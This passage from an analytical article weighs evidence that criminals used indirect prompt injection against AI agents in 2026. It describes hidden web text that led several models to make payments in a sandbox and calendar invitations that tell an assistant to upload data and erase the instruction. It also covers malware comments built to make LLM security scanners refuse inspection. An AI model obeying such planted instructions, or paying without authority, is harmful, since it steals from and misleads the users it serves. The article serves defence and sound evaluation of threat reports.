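Zscaler then gave its own agent a payment tool with no spending limit and tested it on the site with 26 models. Four of them made the payment: two versions of Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler described this as "measurable real-world impact", but it was a demonstration that used a real injection in a sandbox with no real money.

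The second campaign was a website impersonating DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Its hidden text instructed AI systems to treat the fake site as the official one and rank it first. None of the 26 models accepted the fake when Zscaler also supplied the official site. Without the official site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied with other sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was supplied alone. An operator who impersonates a financial service has an obvious criminal motive, so this case leaves less doubt about intent than most of Forcepoint's.

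### Tools for sale

In August, several headlines suggested that criminals had adopted the technique, including Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The primary source, *Notes from Underground* by the email security company Proofpoint, describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for tools that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections. Subscriptions start at about $150 a month.

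The calendar tool puts the injection in an invitation, which can enter someone's calendar before they accept it. An AI assistant that summarises the day's meetings may then read the injection without the victim doing anything. In one example, the injection is an instruction to upload data and then delete the instruction itself, which would remove evidence of the attack.

Proofpoint was less sure about some of the other methods. One PDF contained an instruction to send out all spreadsheets, but in a part of the file that an agent might not process as the seller intended. The file looked clean on VirusTotal, which checks files with many virus scanners, because the injection was the only malicious thing in it.

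An advertisement for a tool doesn't show that anyone has bought it or that it works. Proofpoint didn't say how many sellers or customers there were, and it reported no attacks made with these tools. It called the methods "still experimental" but said they were no longer hypothetical. It suggested, labelling this as speculation, that criminals hadn't switched to attacking AI systems on a large scale because tricking people still works well.

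If criminals start sending injections by email and calendar invitation, attacks could grow quickly even if the number of malicious injections on web pages doesn't change.

Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026) reports that the security company Bitsight followed 16 criminal forums from February to August 2026. Mentions of AI agents, indirect prompt injection and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI systems to tools, rose by 67%. Bitsight combined the three topics, so mentions of injection alone could have risen by much more or much less. Discussion of AI in general rose by 45%. If both figures cover the same posts, the three topics' share of that discussion grew by only about 15% (1.67 ÷ 1.45 = 1.15).

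Forum mentions are also a poor measure of how often an attack is used. Mentions of ransomware fell by 49% on the same forums, but Help Net Security attributes part of that drop to police takedowns and moves to closed channels. Mentions of prompt injection could likewise rise because the topic is fashionable, or fall because attackers have stopped discussing it openly.

### A criminal group's injections

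Google Threat Intelligence Group's September threat tracker, which covers the criminal group TeamPCP, provides the best evidence that criminals have adopted prompt injection. According to @IT's *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, TeamPCP's malware, DUSTMAKER, hides configuration files in the project folders that AI coding assistants use, to make an assistant run the attackers' commands. Its code comments also contain prompt injections aimed at security scanners that use language models.

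The second method relies on the model refusing a request rather than following it. ynet's *גוגל* explains that the comments contain extreme requests about biological or nuclear weapons. A scanner's safety rules may make it refuse to process the whole file, so it never examines the malicious code. A model that is stricter about dangerous requests could therefore be easier to defeat, and a test that measures how often models follow injections would count the refusal as a successful defence. A search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" would also miss the comments.

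The two outlets differ on whether the method works, as ynet describes the malicious code as escaping inspection, while @IT describes an attempt to obstruct the scanner. Either way, the campaign is tied to a known group that attacks for money and built injections into its malware. By the definition used here, prompt injection was operational as a supporting technique in attacks on software developers by September 2026. This doesn't show that it was operational on ordinary web pages.

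Much of the rest of the tracker covers attackers who use AI themselves. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes an attacker who used a coding chatbot and a set of agents to plan and carry out a mass theft of login details in under six hours. That is an operational use of AI, but it did not require planting an instruction for someone else's AI system. Google had not yet seen attackers deploy fully autonomous pipelines against real targets.

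Readers can easily confuse prompt injection with the misuse of AI in general. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's series is titled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, but the series covers AI misuse in general, so the title isn't a conclusion about prompt injection.

### Where the reports stand

| Report | What it observed | What it concluded | Highest level it supports |
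|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42, March | 12 described cases, including a scam aimed at AI ad reviewers | Attackers are actively weaponizing the technique | Planted experiments, plus one scam that comes close to a campaign |
| Google, April | Mostly pranks and experiments, few attempts at data theft | Attackers are experimenting, not yet at scale | Planted experiments |
| Sewani, April | Ten injections, one apparently from a shared template | Active weaponization and organised tooling | Planted experiments, with weak evidence of reused tooling |
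| Zscaler, July | Ten linked payment sites and a fake DeBank | Measurable real-world impact | Campaign tied to an actor, whom nobody has identified |
| Proofpoint, July | Advertisements for four kinds of injection tool | Experimental but no longer hypothetical | Tools for sale |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, September | Injections in TeamPCP's malware | An attempt to obstruct AI security scanners | Campaign tied to an actor |

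None of these reports confirms a victim of an indirect injection or shows repeated profit. Their conclusions differ more than their evidence does, partly because they rest on different assumptions about who planted the text. When Google's team saw a crude injection on a personal website, it suspected an experiment or a prank. Sewani refers to "the attacker" throughout, including for the site with the poem about corn.

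The evidence became stronger during the year. In spring it was mainly isolated pages, but by September it included linked payment scams, tools for sale and a known criminal group. This change is better evidence that criminals are taking up prompt injection than the 32% rise, which depends on a count of unknown size. But part of the change could come from companies looking harder after the first reports attracted attention.

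### How far to trust the reports

Most of these reports are collections of cases that analysts chose. An analyst who has hundreds of pranks and one attempt to steal $5,000 will naturally write about the attempt. Such cases show what attackers can do, but they reveal little about what is typical. Sewani didn't say how many pages Forcepoint had examined to find its ten cases, and Zscaler gave no such number for its two campaigns. Unit 42 published percentages without totals. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether the attacks are common or whether the companies examined a very large number of pages to find them.

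The companies reporting these attacks also sell defences. Unit 42, Sewani and Zscaler each end their reports by listing how their company's products protect customers against the attacks they describe. Google has interests on both sides, because it sells security services but also wants people to trust its AI assistant. These interests don't make the findings false, and outsiders could check the web addresses that the three companies published, but they are a reason to trust what the companies observed more than how they characterise it. Admissions that weaken a company's sales pitch deserve extra weight. Examples include Unit 42's statement that it knew of no confirmed success against an ad reviewer and Proofpoint's statement that the tools were still experimental.

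The reports aren't fully independent of one another either. Unit 42, Sewani and Zscaler published lists with 37 entries in all, but the PayPal page and the running-shoe page each appear twice, so there are 35 different sites. Many of these belong together:

- Zscaler linked ten sites to one GitHub account.
- Two of Unit 42's sites directed money to the same PayPal account.
- Two others were the scam page for military glasses and its checkout page.

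If each of these groups has one operator, the three reports describe at most 24 operators. Some of those are bloggers and pranksters.

Press coverage also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because a reader who counts publications can mistake a few investigations for many confirmations. SC Media and Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, both reported Zscaler's findings. SC Media added an interview, but neither found new victims or sites. Proofpoint cited Unit 42's ad-review case as its one concrete example from the wild.

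Academic studies of threat intelligence suggest that even large companies see only a small part of what attackers do. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of malware fingerprints, and found that the feeds had little in common and were seriously limited in coverage and accuracy.

*A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) found the same problem in expensive commercial services. It compared the indicators (technical traces such as addresses and file fingerprints) that two leading vendors supplied for 22 groups of attackers both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators overlapped. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one listed it about a month after the other on average.

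Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. These customers worried less about coverage than researchers had assumed, and cared more about saving their analysts' time. They mostly judged quality informally. Customers seldom ask for totals and error rates, so vendors may have little commercial reason to publish them.

Both studies show that a company's failure to see an attack is weak evidence that it isn't happening. They also make the small overlap between the 2026 lists unsurprising. The companies may each have found a different part of a much larger set of injections, or they may have found similar injections and published different examples. But both studies examined lists of technical indicators from before AI agents spread, so they can't show whether a verdict such as "weaponized" is right.

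### How the 32% was retold

Google ends its post by forecasting that the threat will soon grow in scale and complexity. Readers who repeat only the 32% figure and the forecast leave out Google's finding that attackers were still experimenting, which answers its original question.

@IT's article included that finding, but its headline claimed that Google had analysed two billion web pages. That figure comes from the size of the archive's monthly snapshots, and Google never gave it as the number of pages it scanned.

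Google described the rise as an uptick. Help Net Security called it "a sharp uptick" under a headline saying that indirect prompt injection was taking hold. The article also reported that neither Google nor Forcepoint had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, a finding that readers of the headline would be unlikely to expect.

Infobae went further in a subheading, calling the 32% a curve and not noise. Outsiders can't tell which it is without Google's counts. Infobae also wrote that a once exotic and expensive attack is now cheap, whereas Google had written that costs were coming down and that it believed the situation could change soon.

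Automated summaries can omit the remaining doubt about whether an attack is operational. The clearest example is an entry about Zscaler's report in a public monitor of AI incidents, OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), which the site marks as AI-generated text. It claims that the two campaigns caused financial losses and that the harm was "realized, not just potential". Zscaler had reported payments by four models in a sandbox with no real funds. Mascellino, who covered the same findings, made clear that they came from Zscaler's own sandboxed tests.

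An entry like this is more harmful than an exaggerated headline, because researchers may later count it as a confirmed incident. The OECD warns that the monitor's content doesn't represent its official views, but researchers are unlikely to copy that warning into a spreadsheet of incidents.

Unit 42 described the PayPal page in March, and Sewani described it in April. Google's post contains no payment example, but readers could easily credit the page to Google because Google and Forcepoint published in the same week and journalists covered them together. That mistake would make the 32% sound like a rise in attempts to steal money, when Google's malicious category covers data theft and destruction.

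### Defending before there are victims

A company that waits for confirmed victims before it protects its agents may become a victim itself. Proofpoint warned defenders not to become complacent while they wait for the first large attacks. Attackers can plant text long before agents with the right permissions read it, and a successful injection may leave few traces, so attackers may have been making money for months by the time investigators confirm several victims.

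This is a good argument for taking precautions early, but it doesn't turn weak evidence into strong evidence. The level of evidence a company needs depends on what it is deciding. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of a preventable attack × loss it would cause > cost of the precaution

Suppose a company spends $1,000 a year in staff time to have a person approve its agent's payments, and a successful attack would cost it $50,000. The approval step pays for itself if it prevents an attack that has more than a 2% chance of happening each year. A demonstration that the company's own agent follows injected instructions, together with signs that criminals are preparing to use them, could justify an estimate above 2%. The approval step would also catch the agent's own mistakes, which strengthens the case for it.

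A more expensive decision needs better evidence. A company that moved most of its budget for ordinary phishing to prompt injection defences would give up protection against attacks that are known to claim victims every day. Proofpoint says attackers have been slow to adopt prompt injection because deceiving people still works well, which is a reason not to shift the budget yet.
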